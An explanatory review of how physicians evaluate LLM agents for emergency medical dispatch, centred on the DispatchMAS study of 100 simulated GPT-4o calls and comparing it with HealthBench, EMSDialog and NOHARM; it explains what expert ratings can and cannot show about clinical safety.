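# Physician Evaluation of LLM Agents in Emergency Medical Dispatch: What Expert Raters Can and Cannot Establish About Clinical Safety

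## How emergency medical dispatch works and where clinicians judge AI

Emergency medical dispatchers answer emergency medical calls, judge how urgent they are, send help and instruct the caller until it arrives. In some centres one dispatcher handles the whole call, while in others call-taking and ambulance assignment are separate jobs. Dispatchers work by voice and under time pressure, and they cannot see the patient.

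Large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now hold a conversation of this kind. Researchers set up the model as an LLM agent, which carries out a task over many steps. In dispatch, the agent questions the caller, decides on a response and contacts the ambulance service. Early tests use simulated calls, in which an actor or a second AI plays the caller. Physicians then read and score the transcripts. In *DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), for example, four physicians judged 100 such calls. Whether scores like these can establish that a system is safe depends on what a dispatcher does and which mistakes hurt people.

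### One call, from pick-up to arrival

A man in his sixties collapses at home with his wife in the room, and she rings the emergency number. This is a typical cardiac arrest call. *What factors delay initiation of bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest?* (Farquharson, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) analysed 200 randomly chosen recordings from the Scottish Ambulance Service, in which 61% of the patients were male and the caller was most often a spouse. The dispatcher gave instructions for chest compressions in all 200 calls, so the sample gives good timings for each step but leaves out the cardiac arrests that dispatchers missed.

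Dispatchers ask for the address first. In an old US government training manual catalogued by NCJRS, the justice department's reference service, the dispatcher establishes the location, then the chief complaint (the main problem), then a callback number, before asking detailed questions. Scottish dispatchers needed a median of 36 seconds for location and contact details. A toolkit from the resuscitation equipment maker Laerdal (2024) sets a goal of under 30 seconds for the address alone. If the address is wrong, the ambulance may not reach the patient, and without a callback number the dispatcher cannot correct the mistake once the line drops. In cardiac arrest, survival falls by 7–10% for each minute without intervention, according to the scoping review *Experiences, challenges, and best practices of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation*.

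Next the dispatcher works out the main complaint. The wife may say that her husband has fainted, is having a fit, or won't wake up. The dispatcher needs to know whether he is conscious and whether he is breathing normally. If the answer to both is no, the dispatcher assumes an out-of-hospital cardiac arrest, meaning that his heart has stopped and he needs chest compressions (cardiopulmonary resuscitation, or CPR) at once. *Barriers to recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency calls* describes how Copenhagen's dispatchers open with "How can I help you?" and then go straight to consciousness and breathing. Gasping often follows a cardiac arrest, and a relative who hears it may report that he is breathing. If the dispatcher accepts that answer, nobody starts compressions. The American Heart Association's *Telecommunicator CPR Recommendations and Performance Measures* sets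 a benchmark of a median of under 90 seconds from the start of the call to recognition. It also sets a goal of recognising 75% of the arrests that ambulance crews later confirm, so a centre can meet the goal and still miss one arrest in four.

The dispatcher then sets a priority. In the Swiss canton of Vaud, the setting of *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre*, priority 1 means the ambulance leaves immediately with lights and siren because the patient's life may be at risk. Priority 2 means it leaves immediately without them, and priority 3 means it leaves later. Under-triage is giving a case less urgency than it needs, and over-triage is giving it more. The collapsed man would be under-triaged if the dispatcher took him for a faint, and the ambulance would then arrive too late. Over-triage mostly harms other patients, because an ambulance rushing to a faint is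 not free for the next cardiac arrest. The transcript of the first call will not show that harm.

Dispatchers decide which units to send as well as how urgently to send them. For its most urgent calls, Copenhagen can send a physician's critical care unit together with a paramedic ambulance, a paramedic ambulance alone, or an ambulance with emergency medical technicians. The wrong choice can bring a crew without the skills the patient needs. Finishing every question before sending anyone wastes minutes, so the American Heart Association wants an ambulance on its way as soon as the caller answers no to either the consciousness or the breathing question.

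While the ambulance is on its way, the dispatcher gives pre-arrival instructions. For this patient, that means getting him flat on his back on the floor and talking his wife through compressions. In the Scottish recordings, callers took a median of 40 seconds to get the patient flat, with the longest taking over 11 minutes. After being told to start compressions, they took a median of 50 seconds to begin, with the longest taking over 7 minutes. When callers worried that the patient was too heavy, the median time to get him flat was 136 seconds, against 33 seconds in other calls. The median time from recognition to first compression was 151 seconds. The American Heart Association's benchmark is under 150 seconds from the start of the call, so the typical Scottish call exceeded it even without counting the time taken to recognise the arrest.

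Missing, late or confusing instructions can be fatal to a patient in cardiac arrest. Giving compressions to an adult whose heart is beating is far less dangerous. About 1 in 50 of these patients is injured, and the American Heart Association reports that all of those injuries were to the chest wall. A dispatcher who is unsure whether a patient is in cardiac arrest therefore does better to start compression instructions.

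Meanwhile the dispatcher updates the crew on the road, for example that the patient is breathing again or that the front door is locked. In Li and colleagues' six-phase model of the call, these updates are a separate phase between dispatch and pre-arrival instructions. The last phase is closure. In a call described in the US guide *CPR LifeLinks Toolkit*, the dispatcher stays on the line until firefighters have taken over compressions from the patient's daughter. A dispatcher who hangs up sooner leaves a tiring caller alone, and compressions may slow or stop without anybody noticing. On less urgent calls, where the dispatcher hangs up before the ambulance arrives, the equivalent mistake is failing to tell the caller to ring back if the patient gets worse.

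### Scripts, indexes and the people who use them

Most centres give dispatchers a protocol, but some protocols are stricter than others. The Medical Priority Dispatch System is at the strict end. EMRA, the emergency medicine residents' association, describes it as a computer script that takes the caller through yes/no questions. The answers place the call under one of 33 standard complaints and determine both the response and the instructions. Norwegian dispatchers have more freedom. *Does the Norwegian emergency medical dispatch classification as non-urgent predict no need* explains that they conduct a semi-structured interview using an index, which sorts cases by signs and symptoms into 39 groups and several levels of urgency. Dispatchers in Vaud have even more freedom, since they choose all their questions except two compulsory ones about consciousness and breathing.

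These differences affect how AI is judged. Where a script exists, a reviewer can check whether the dispatcher asked each question. Vaud has no full list of questions, so the reviewer has to use clinical judgment to decide whether the questions were sensible, which makes disagreement more likely.

Staffing varies just as much. In the United States, 911 calls go to local answering points. Trained dispatchers, who need not be clinicians, handle the calls using scripts, while separate radio dispatchers coordinate the vehicles. In mainland China, calls to 120, the medical emergency number, go to hospital-based emergency centres that send ambulances and provide medical oversight. Ambulances there commonly carry a physician, a nurse and a driver. Li and colleagues, who compare the two systems, note that the roles of medically trained call-taker, dispatcher and field provider often overlap in Chinese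 centres.

The Nordic countries differ in how much they rely on nurses to handle emergency medical calls. Norwegian law requires licensed health workers, and nurses take most calls from the public while paramedics send the ambulances. In Copenhagen, 70% of medical dispatchers are nurses and 30% are paramedics, all with six weeks of extra training, according to *Description of call handling in emergency medical dispatch centres in Scandinavia*. *Medical dispatchers’ perception of the interaction with the caller during emergency calls* explains that they decide on the medical response and "technical dispatchers" then assign the vehicles. In Stockholm, only 20% of the staff were registered nurses in 2016. Swedish operators need six months of training and certification but no formal medical education, according to *The potential of new prediction models for emergency medical dispatch prioritisation*.

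"As good as a human dispatcher" is therefore a vague standard, because the dispatcher could be a Norwegian nurse free to use their own judgment or an American call-taker following a script. A physician who rates transcripts may never have done either job.

### Tasks for AI

AI in a dispatch centre can do anything from helping with typing to answering calls, and the possible harm varies with the role. Transcription and translation are among the less harmful uses. A transcription error matters less when a human is also listening. Translation is riskier because a dispatcher who does not speak the caller's language cannot easily notice if "not breathing" is translated as "breathing".

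Many centres first use AI for non-emergency calls. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) reports that an AI assistant in Jefferson County, Colorado, handles up to 40% of calls on the administrative line. NTIA's *Improving 911 Operations with Artificial Intelligence* recommends using software during storms to divert damage reports and weather questions to other departments. Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reports that a regional centre in the state planned to phase in AI with multilingual support for these calls. The main risk to patients is that an emergency comes in on the non-emergency line, for example when a caller rings about a minor fall and mentions chest pain in passing.

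Alert software listens to the emergency call alongside the dispatcher and flags conditions such as a probable cardiac arrest, while the dispatcher keeps control. It can fail by missing a real emergency, or by giving so many false alarms that staff start ignoring it. AI is already used on some medical calls. Seattle's fire department used it for more than two years, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026).

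Ranking is a different task, in which software can suggest which patients should get an ambulance first when there aren't enough for everyone waiting. Moving one patient up the queue moves another down, so reviewers can see the software's mistakes only by looking at the whole queue.

An LLM agent that handles an entire call is responsible for every step, from taking the address to closing the call. It can make all the mistakes a human dispatcher can, and no one is there to catch them unless a person supervises the call.

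It is hard to tell from the published figures how far centres have got along this range. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported in December that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. That figure counts a centre still comparing products the same as one that uses a system every day. A day later, SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) put the share at two-thirds for what appears to be the same survey, which it credits to the professional association APCO International and RapidSOS, a company that sells technology to 911 centres. "Exploring" evidently covers more than "evaluating". Neither figure isolates the centres where AI handles emergency medical calls. The professionals surveyed wanted AI to start with transcription, non-emergency calls and translation,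 and they broadly agreed that it will never replace human staff. In an earlier survey that EMS1 covered, only 4% of centres used automated tools to screen calls.

### Three jobs for clinicians

Clinicians evaluate these systems in different roles, and publications do not always distinguish between the roles. One role is that of the rater, who reads a transcript or an answer and scores it on a fixed questionnaire, often from 1 to 5. A helpfulness rating, for example, records the rater's opinion of how useful the advice seems and involves no measurement of a patient.

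Clinicians can also set the reference standard for scoring an AI system. A panel reads short written cases, known as vignettes, and decides what priority each deserves. Researchers then compare the system's decisions with the panel's and count under-triage and over-triage. The panel can work without seeing the AI's output, which keeps fluent prose from swaying its judgment. The validity of the scores depends on whether the panel was right and whether the vignettes contained what real callers would have said.

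The American Heart Association recommends reviewing the dispatch recording of every call in which crews attempt resuscitation and linking it to the crew's report, though it concedes that such reviews are laborious and that a subset of calls can give an accurate picture. The reviewer, who may be a supervisor with no clinical licence, notes how long each step took and why the dispatcher missed an arrest or lost time. A medical director issues the protocols and oversees the process. The reviewer knows from the crew's report what was actually wrong with the patient, which a rater of simulated calls cannot know. Laerdal's toolkit uses the same scorecard for simulations and reviews of real cases, but only the real cases can show that a confident, tidy call ended with the wrong ambulance at the wrong time.

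### Safety, quality and compliance

Patient safety depends on how often a system harms patients and how badly, so counting mistakes is not enough to measure safety. A dispatcher who tells callers to start unneeded chest compressions ten times but misses no cardiac arrest is safer than one whose only mistake is missing an arrest.

Quality is how well the dispatcher conducts the call, including whether the questions are clear, the tone is calm and the advice is complete. A rater can judge much of that from a transcript. Protocol compliance is narrower, and concerns whether the dispatcher asked the required questions and met the required times. A call can do well on both measures and still be unsafe. Suppose the husband is in cardiac arrest but his wife says he is breathing, and the dispatcher follows the script courteously and exactly, then records the case as a faint. The call would pass a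 compliance audit and might earn high quality ratings, but the man could die. A dispatcher who skipped half the questions and had the wife start compressions would score lower but give him a better chance of survival.

Some evidence suggests that compliance and outcome diverge in practice too. *Evaluation of telephone-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation recommendations for out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* examined 2,574 cases, of which 1,125 involved CPR instructions by telephone; 135 patients survived. Meeting one published set of performance measures had no statistically significant association with survival. For two criteria from another set, time to recognition and time to first compression, the adjusted odds ratios were 1.01 and 0.99, where 1 means no difference. The paper presents these ratios as comparing calls that met the criterion with calls that did not, which would make the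 differences negligible. If the ratios were instead per second of delay, 0.99 would nearly halve the odds of survival over a minute. The study is also observational, so it does not show that speed is unimportant. Among patients whose callers received CPR instructions, survival was higher when the ambulance took less than eight minutes, and a rater cannot tell from the transcript of a simulated call how long the ambulance would take.

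## The DispatchMAS study: four physicians rate 100 simulated calls

For DispatchMAS, physicians rated 100 simulated calls in which Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, play both the caller and the dispatcher. "MAS" stands for multi-agent system, a set of AI agents that talk to each other or divide a task. The team offers the system as a platform for studying calls and testing protocols, and wants any tools developed from it to support dispatchers rather than replace them. But the physicians still scored an AI on a dispatcher's work, and their scores are the study's main evidence that it did the work well.

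### How a simulated call runs

The dispatcher agent draws on a knowledge base that the team compiled largely from the US government's training curriculum for dispatchers. For each of 32 chief complaints, it lists the usual causes and symptoms, the standard pre-arrival instructions, and notes on children and pregnant women.

Before each of the dispatcher agent's turns, the software updates a running summary of the call. A classifier then picks one of the 32 complaints and a priority. If the caller has not said enough to identify the problem, the classifier picks a category called "Lack of Information". The software looks up only the rules and instructions for the chosen complaint and adds them to the model's prompt, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. The model then writes a single question or instruction in plain language.

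Suppose the caller agent is playing the wife whose husband has collapsed at home. If she opens with "Please hurry, it's my husband", the classifier has no symptoms to classify, so it picks "Lack of Information" and the dispatcher agent asks what has happened. If she answers that he has fainted, the classifier may choose fainting, and the rules for fainting go into the prompt. Then she mentions a snoring noise. Because the classifier runs again at every turn, it can now switch to cardiac arrest, and only then does the dispatcher agent receive the instructions for chest compressions. GPT-4o can explain chest compressions without those instructions, but a separate rule forbids treatment advice from outside the protocol, so it should not do so while the call has the wrong label.

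Other fixed rules limit the dispatcher agent to one action per turn and require it to deal with danger at the scene and threats to life first. It may not offer a diagnosis, and it must end every call with a safety reminder, such as telling the caller to ring back if the situation changes. When a call needs the police or fire service, the agent contacts them through a software command, and a language model generates their reply.

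The caller agent gets a background story with the caller's relationship to the patient, the place, the time of day and the visible symptoms, but not the patient's hospital record. It must talk like a layperson who knows only what is in the story. Li and colleagues used five sample 911 calls from dispatcher training materials to tune its tone, and gave the same samples to the dispatcher agent. Because one model wrote both sides of every conversation with the same examples, these callers may have been easier for the dispatcher agent to understand than real ones would be. The study had no human callers for comparison.

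### Fifty hospital records

The cases come from MIMIC-III, a research database of de-identified records from patients admitted to critical care units at a single large hospital (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*). The database therefore leaves out people who called about something minor and people who died before reaching hospital. Over-triage is hard to study with these cases because every patient turned out to be seriously ill.

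Li and colleagues hand-picked 50 adult emergency admissions whose records had enough detail to build a story from. The patients were aged 19 to 100, and 26 were men. None were children, although the knowledge base has notes on them. The team gave each patient two of six caller types, which produced the 100 calls. The types are the patient, a bystander, a relative or associate, several callers at once, someone who may have caused the emergency, and a caller with limited English.

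Of the 50 records, only 8 were life-critical events, 15 were traumatic incidents, and 27 were other individual complaints. With two calls per record, about 16 of the 100 calls involved life-critical events, where a dispatcher's mistake is most likely to kill. The calls covered 32 complaints, an average of about three calls each, so the physicians probably saw very few cardiac arrests.

Every simulated caller was at "123 Main Street". Li and colleagues fixed the address to keep the scenarios comparable, and they acknowledge that this excluded incomplete addresses, landmarks, flat numbers, rural locations and callers on the move. Locating the caller, the dispatcher's first task, was therefore about as easy as it can be.

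All the calls were in English. In a side experiment, the team compared fluent callers with callers whose English was limited, using 40 calls for each group, and found no statistically significant differences. The team simulated limited English by prompting callers to use short phrases, make grammatical errors and sometimes misunderstand. It did not test callers who spoke another language or needed an interpreter.

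### Thirteen questions

The physicians read each dialogue in one panel of a screen and filled in a questionnaire in the other. The questionnaire had 13 items in three groups. Five were yes/no questions and eight used a scale from 1 to 5.

| Item | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Guidance** | | |
| Did the dispatcher give advice? | Yes/no | Yes in 91% |
| Was the amount of advice adequate? | 1–5 | Mostly 4 or 5 |
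| Was the advice helpful to the caller? | 1–5 | Mostly 4 or 5 |
| **Dispatch** | | |
| Was the number of questions reasonable? | 1–5 | 3 in 37% |
| Were the questions relevant to finding the problem? | 1–5 | Mostly 4 or 5 |
| Did the dispatcher contact the correct other services? | Yes/no | Yes in 94% |
| Did the dispatcher tell the caller to ring back if necessary? | Yes/no | Yes in 97% |
| Did the dispatcher obtain and confirm the location? | Yes/no | No figure in the article's text |
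| **Interaction** (n = 80) | | |
| Did the dispatcher explain the need for several questions before sending help? | 1–5 | 4 or 5 in 70 (87.5%) |
| Did the dispatcher establish how the caller knew about the problem? | Yes/no | Yes in 72 (90%) |
| Did the two reach a clear shared understanding of the main problem? | 1–5 | 4 or 5 in 70 (87.5%) |
| Did the dispatcher handle resistance without escalating it? | 1–5 | 4 or 5 in 77 (96.3%) |
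| Did the dispatcher acknowledge the caller's stance and role? | 1–5 | 4 or 5 in 77 (96.3%) |

The scale runs from 1 ("strongly dissatisfied") through 3 ("acceptable") to 5 ("very satisfied"), so a physician who gives the advice a 5 for helpfulness is reporting satisfaction with it. That physician may well have spotted no danger in the advice, but the questionnaire contained no instruction to look for any.

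None of the 13 items covers whether the advice could harm the patient, whether the dispatcher missed a time-critical condition, or whether the priority was right, even though the software sets a priority at every turn. The closest item is shared understanding of the main problem, but a caller and a dispatcher can agree on the wrong problem, for example that a man in cardiac arrest has fainted.

The item on explaining the questions has a different flaw, because it is worded for a dispatcher who asks several questions "before sending help", contrary to the American Heart Association's advice on cardiac arrest. A dispatcher who politely explained a dangerous delay could earn a 5, while one who sent the ambulance at once would have nothing to explain.

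Auditors of human dispatchers record more concrete facts. The Swedish audit form in *Outline and validation of a new dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation educational bundle* has 12 mandatory entries, including whether and when the dispatcher recognised the need for CPR and when the caller gave the first compression. Auditors use the form for calls that a national registry has confirmed as cardiac arrests, so they record a missed arrest as a "no".

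The location item also has a stricter equivalent in *Dispatch guideline adherence and response interval*. Researchers drew 300 recordings from seven Norwegian dispatch centres and noted whether the dispatcher had the location within one minute or within two. They counted anything later, or no location at all, as a failure. In DispatchMAS, a dispatcher who got the address in the last line of the call could still receive a "yes".

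Some auditors also ask whether a patient died because of the call. *Preventable deaths following emergency medical dispatch* drew on almost 200,000 Danish emergency calls and examined same-day deaths among patients whom dispatchers had not placed in the most urgent group. The auditors judged none of the deaths preventable and 18 potentially preventable, and in 13 of those 18 the dispatcher had not followed the protocol. That finding gives Li and colleagues a good reason to tie their agent to a protocol, but their questionnaire has no item on whether the agent followed it.

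Simulated calls have no outcomes to audit, but the team had hospital records from MIMIC-III, which include diagnostic codes and survival data. The team could have used these to check whether the complaint and priority the agent chose fitted the illness that put the patient in critical care. The match would have been imperfect, since a patient's condition can change between the call and the ward, but the check would have exposed the worst under-triage.

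### The raters and their scores

The four raters were licensed physicians who had completed training or rotations in emergency medicine and had experience in acute triage. Li and colleagues recruited for prehospital experience in both the American 911 and Chinese 120 systems so that the ratings would reflect both. They do not describe any of the raters as a working dispatcher or paramedic, and they suggest adding both to a larger panel.

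Before rating, the physicians practised on a calibration set so that they would use the scale in the same way. They did not know which version of the model had produced each transcript. This blinding could do little to stop them from favouring one group over another, because the main evaluation covered a single system and included no transcripts from human dispatchers.

All four physicians scored the same 20 calls, and each also scored a share of the rest. Their agreement on the shared calls, measured by Gwet's AC1, was above 0.70 for every item. AC1 corrects for chance agreement and stays high when almost all cases get the same score. The article's text gives only this threshold, so readers cannot tell whether the physicians agreed as well on how helpful the advice was as on whether the dispatcher told the caller to call back.

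The callback result, at 97%, is the highest of the yes/no scores and perhaps the least informative. The prompt told the dispatcher agent to end every call with a safety reminder, so the physicians were mostly checking whether it followed that instruction. The 3% of calls in which they found no such advice are more interesting. Either the agent broke or loosely interpreted one of its simplest rules, or a physician overlooked the line.

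The dispatcher gave no advice in 9% of calls. The article describes the other 91% in one place as a share of all cases and in another as a share of the scenarios where advice was necessary. If the second description is correct, roughly one caller in eleven who needed instructions got none. Missing advice matters more for a patient in cardiac arrest than for one with a sprained wrist, but the article does not report which complaints the calls without advice involved.

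The 94% for contacting the correct services has the same problem. A "no" could mean that the agent did not contact the fire service after a car crash, or that it sent the police to a simple fall. If all the wrong contacts were among the 16 or so life-critical calls, the agent would have failed in more than a third of them. Nothing suggests this happened, but the article reports the ratings only for all calls together, so a reader cannot rule it out.

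The physicians rated the number of questions lowest, giving it a 3 in 37% of calls. The team cannot tell from a 3 whether the dispatcher asked too many questions, which delays the instructions, or too few, which leaves the dispatcher guessing. They therefore don't know whether the dispatcher should ask fewer questions or more.

The interaction results cover 80 cases rather than 100, and the article does not explain why. The 80 could be the calls left after setting aside the 20 shared ones, or the questionnaires from four physicians who each rated the same 20 calls. If they are questionnaires, the results describe only 20 conversations. It is also odd that all 80 cases have a score for handling resistance, since that item applies only when a caller resists, and nobody instructed the callers in the ordinary calls to be difficult. Some physicians were probably giving high marks for handling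 a problem that never arose.

The physicians differed significantly in how they rated the relevance of the questions (F = 4.301, p = 0.007) and whether the dispatcher had contacted the correct services (chi-squared 16.0, p = 0.001). Physician 4 consistently scored relevance lower than physician 1 did. Li and colleagues did not adjust for running several tests. A strict correction for 13 tests would leave only the second difference, on contacting the correct services, significant.

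The disagreement over services is more troubling, because that item seems to be a matter of fact. The article gives no counts for each physician, but a chi-squared of exactly 16.0 could result, for example, if one physician judged the services wrong on 5 of the 20 shared calls and the other three never did. The physicians may have been applying different national habits, or one may have read more carefully. The team could have relied less on opinion, because its protocols already list the outside services that each complaint may require.

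### Measures without a rater

Li and colleagues also ran automated checks on the language. The dispatcher's messages were 73.7% neutral in sentiment and 90.4% neutral in emotion. Their mean reading-ease score was 80.9 out of 100, about the level of an American sixth or seventh grader. A politeness classifier labeled 60% of them polite and none impolite, but it was trained on artificial customer-service conversations, and the team treats its labels as approximate. Plain language matters when a frightened person has to follow instructions, but none of these checks measure whether the instructions are correct.

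The team did not time the agent's responses but estimated them with a simulated clock based on the number of utterances in each transcript. They caution in the methods section that the result does not measure real delay. By this clock, the agent took 1.8 seconds per turn in life-critical events and 2.1 to 2.4 seconds in other calls, which the abstract reports as a faster response. The agent did use shorter and more direct messages in the urgent calls, and it gathered the key facts earlier in them. It is unknown whether it could recognise a cardiac arrest within the American Heart Association's 90 seconds. A live voice system would have to turn speech into text and back, and cope with a caller who talks over it.

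The article also mentions a "guidance accuracy" score, which the team took from the transcripts. This score is closer to a measure of safety than anything on the physicians' questionnaire, but the main text gives no figure for it.

### How the dispatcher failed

Li and colleagues reviewed a selection of failed calls and named two patterns, "question overload" and "premature misclassification". They do not report in the main text how often either occurred.

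Question overload is consistent with the lukewarm scores for the number of questions, and with another of the team's experiments that varied only how the dispatcher asked questions, using the same cases. Asking one question at a time gave the best results. Bundling several together made the conversation harder to manage and lowered perceived efficiency. In a further experiment, the caller resisted questions, knew little about the patient or described the problem vaguely. Resistance harmed the interaction and the pace most. The main 100 calls had no such planned obstacles, so they were probably easier than the calls on a difficult shift in a real centre.

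Premature misclassification is more dangerous, because the label decides which instructions the agent receives. *Features of Emergency Medical System calls*, a systematic review, describes research in which human dispatchers made a similar mistake. Those who pursued the caller's account of the problem before checking consciousness and breathing were slower to recognise cardiac arrest and start CPR instructions. Seizures caused by cardiac arrest led to similar delays. DispatchMAS requires the agent to deal with threats to life first, and its classifier can reclassify the call at every turn, but the failed calls show that these protections did not always work. A physician could mark down such a call for irrelevant questions, but the questionnaire had no place to record that the dispatcher had pursued the wrong emergency.

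### What the study left out

No human dispatcher handled the same cases, so we can't tell whether 94% for contacting the right services is better or worse than ordinary practice. Li and colleagues could have made this comparison by having the caller agent call trained dispatchers instead of another AI. They cite an earlier system, Sim911, that uses an AI caller to train human dispatchers.

The team did not measure how often the agent hallucinated, meaning that it stated something false or invented as if it were true. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their claims about hallucination rest on qualitative review and expert judgment. They also did not test GPT-4o without the knowledge base and the fixed rules. The article suggests that these safeguards made the agent more consistent and safer. This is plausible, but without that comparison, the physicians' scores cannot separate the effect of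 the safeguards from what GPT-4o would have done without them.

### From preprint to journal

The team first posted the study as a preprint in October 2025, with bolder conclusions. They wrote that the findings supported using the system for dispatcher training and protocol evaluation, and as a foundation for real-time decision support. They also described a route to "safely integrating" AI agents into emergency work, and said that combining physician ratings with language checks supported safe deployment.

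The journal version of March 2026 makes narrower claims. It presents DispatchMAS as a controlled environment for analysing calls and testing protocols, which might later yield ideas for decision support. Li and colleagues now state that any claim about better patient outcomes would need testing on real emergency calls and comparison with existing dispatch systems. They also added the limitations about the single address and the unmeasured hallucinations.

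The journal version reports the same main results as the preprint, including the headline percentages, the agreement threshold and the two differences between raters. It adds a location item and five interaction items to the preprint's seven-item questionnaire. The team therefore drew a more modest conclusion from largely the same scores, which support only this later conclusion. In the journal abstract, however, the team is still too confident in writing that the physicians' ratings "confirmed the system's high performance".

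### An old model and a current method

GPT-4o was already an old model when the journal published the study, so its scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. A newer model might ask fewer needless questions and recognise the main problem sooner. Its scores would still need careful reading, because a 5 for helpfulness means the physician was very satisfied with the advice, whichever model wrote it.

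Researchers still rely on small expert panels. For *DischargeBench* (September 2026), two emergency physicians rated an AI that plays patients in 48 cases, using a four-point agreement scale. They conversed with it themselves, whereas the DispatchMAS physicians only read transcripts. In *When Should a Virtual Patient Ask?* (November 2026), eight nursing experts used a five-point scale to score 40 conversations between nursing students and a simulated patient, with three experts scoring each conversation. Four AI models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, then scored the same conversations on the same scale.

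## Three views of what clinician judgment can show

Researchers who test medical AI disagree about how much physicians' scores show about safety. Some treat structured ratings as early evidence that is good enough to identify which systems deserve further work. Others want clinicians to agree on the right answers before the test, so that researchers can count the system's errors. The strictest researchers accept only measured effects on live calls. These views overlap, since Li and colleagues rely on ratings but also want evidence from real calls before anyone claims better outcomes.

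### Ratings as early evidence

Li and colleagues argue that the qualities physicians scored in their DispatchMAS study are "mechanistically linked" to patient outcomes, and they cite earlier research for each link. Clear, prompt instructions are associated with more bystander action and better survival in time-critical emergencies. Response times tend to be shorter when the dispatcher gets a reliable location early, and targeted questions bring out warning symptoms, so the dispatcher misses fewer serious cases. Callers are more likely to cooperate when they know why the dispatcher is asking so many questions.

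Much of this is plausible, but the links hold only if the dispatcher has understood the emergency. The argument also depends on physicians being more satisfied with questions or advice that would work better with a real caller.

Li and colleagues claim only a limited role for their ratings. They describe simulation as an intermediate step between developing a method and using it in an emergency service, and they want trials and formal regulatory review before anyone uses the method outside simulation.

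Physician ratings of simulated calls are a useful first step because they put no patient at risk. If an agent tells a caller to give water to an unconscious man, a physician can spot the mistake in the transcript, and the developers can fix it before the system speaks to a real caller. Having four physicians rate 100 transcripts also costs far less than running a trial.

The speed of evaluation also matters, because developers replace their models so often. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May (OpenAI, *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, 2026). A Swedish trial of a dispatch tool that was not a language model took nearly four years to recruit its patients (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, 2026). An LLM agent would be several generations out of date by the end of such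 a trial.

OpenAI's HealthBench uses physicians' judgment on a far larger scale than DispatchMAS. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries helped build it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Some of the conversations are synthetic, and others come from people who probed models for weaknesses. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the answers. For a message about a collapsed husband, one criterion might be that the answer tells the user to ring the emergency number immediately. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a language model, GPT-4.1, is used to check which ones an answer meets. Anyone who doubts a score can read the criteria behind it, which is not possible with a helpfulness rating of 4 out of 5.

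OpenAI also had physicians grade a sample of answers by hand. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed 60,896 of these judgments from 186 physicians. Each case was one answer judged against one criterion, usually by two physicians. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and in 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. The physicians marked the criterion as met in 77% of their judgments, and two people guessing at that rate would agree about 65% of the time, compared with the 77.5% observed. OpenAI reported agreement of 55–75% between physicians, and about the same between physicians and GPT-4.1. Its figures are probably lower because its measure gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria.

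One of Borgohain and Mariathas's results supports using ratings to catch gross errors. Physicians mostly agreed when an answer was clearly good or clearly bad, and split over borderline ones. Part of this pattern is automatic, because the same grades were used to measure both quality and agreement. Borderline answers can also still do harm. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark that also uses physicians' criteria, the weakest agreement often involved plausible answers that did not spell out when a problem becomes an emergency. On a dispatch call, that could mean telling a caller to keep an eye on a patient without explaining what should make them call back.

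Unlike the DispatchMAS team, OpenAI has compared its models with physicians. In 2026 it followed HealthBench with HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases in which a clinician consults the model. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that the benchmark's scores are adjusted for length, because the length of an answer can influence an automated grader. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, answers by physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and GPT-5.4 running inside OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0. The Decoder cautions that OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it.

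In another comparison, which OpenAI published in June 2026, a panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those from physicians and older models. The panel also found that the model less often missed red flags or failed to ask for context it needed. Dispatchers need both skills. But the physicians who wrote answers had no time limit, so the comparison does not show how they or the model would do with a frightened caller on the line.

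Some projects rely on a single rater. In *EMSDialog*, Ge, Murtaza and colleagues (2026) used AI to write 4,414 conversations between ambulance crews, patients and bystanders, based on real ambulance records. The conversations take place at the scene rather than on an emergency line. One certified emergency medical services professional reviewed a sample of 43, one for each diagnosis, alongside conversations that other methods had produced from the same records. The ratings separated the methods well on realism but barely on safety. The professional judged 91% of EMSDialog's lines realistic, against 35% for another method, NoteChat. Both scored 100% on safety, and the lowest safety score for any method was almost 97%.

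NoteChat's perfect safety score may be correct, since stilted advice can be harmless. But the professional judged safety line by line, so if a crew forgot to do something, there was no line to mark as unsafe. A manual check of the same 43 conversations found that they contained about 83% of the medical details in the ambulance records. Many of the missing details were probably unimportant, but readers can't tell from the safety score. Ge and colleagues call for more expert review, mainly because AI judges assessed most of the conversations and may have missed clinical subtleties.

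### Right answers fixed in advance

If a panel has already decided that a patient needs priority 1 and the system assigns priority 3, anyone can see the error, whereas a helpfulness rating has no such reference to check it against. Researchers can count these priority errors, separate the dangerous ones from the merely wasteful ones, and run the same cases on later models. They have used this method to test ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, and triage software that follows written guidelines.

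Counting errors can show how often AI advice risks severe harm and what kinds of error are involved. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) introduced a benchmark, NOHARM, built from cases in which a primary care clinician consults a specialist. Experts made 12,747 judgments about 4,249 possible ways of managing the patients, an average of three each. The researchers then tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and over 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

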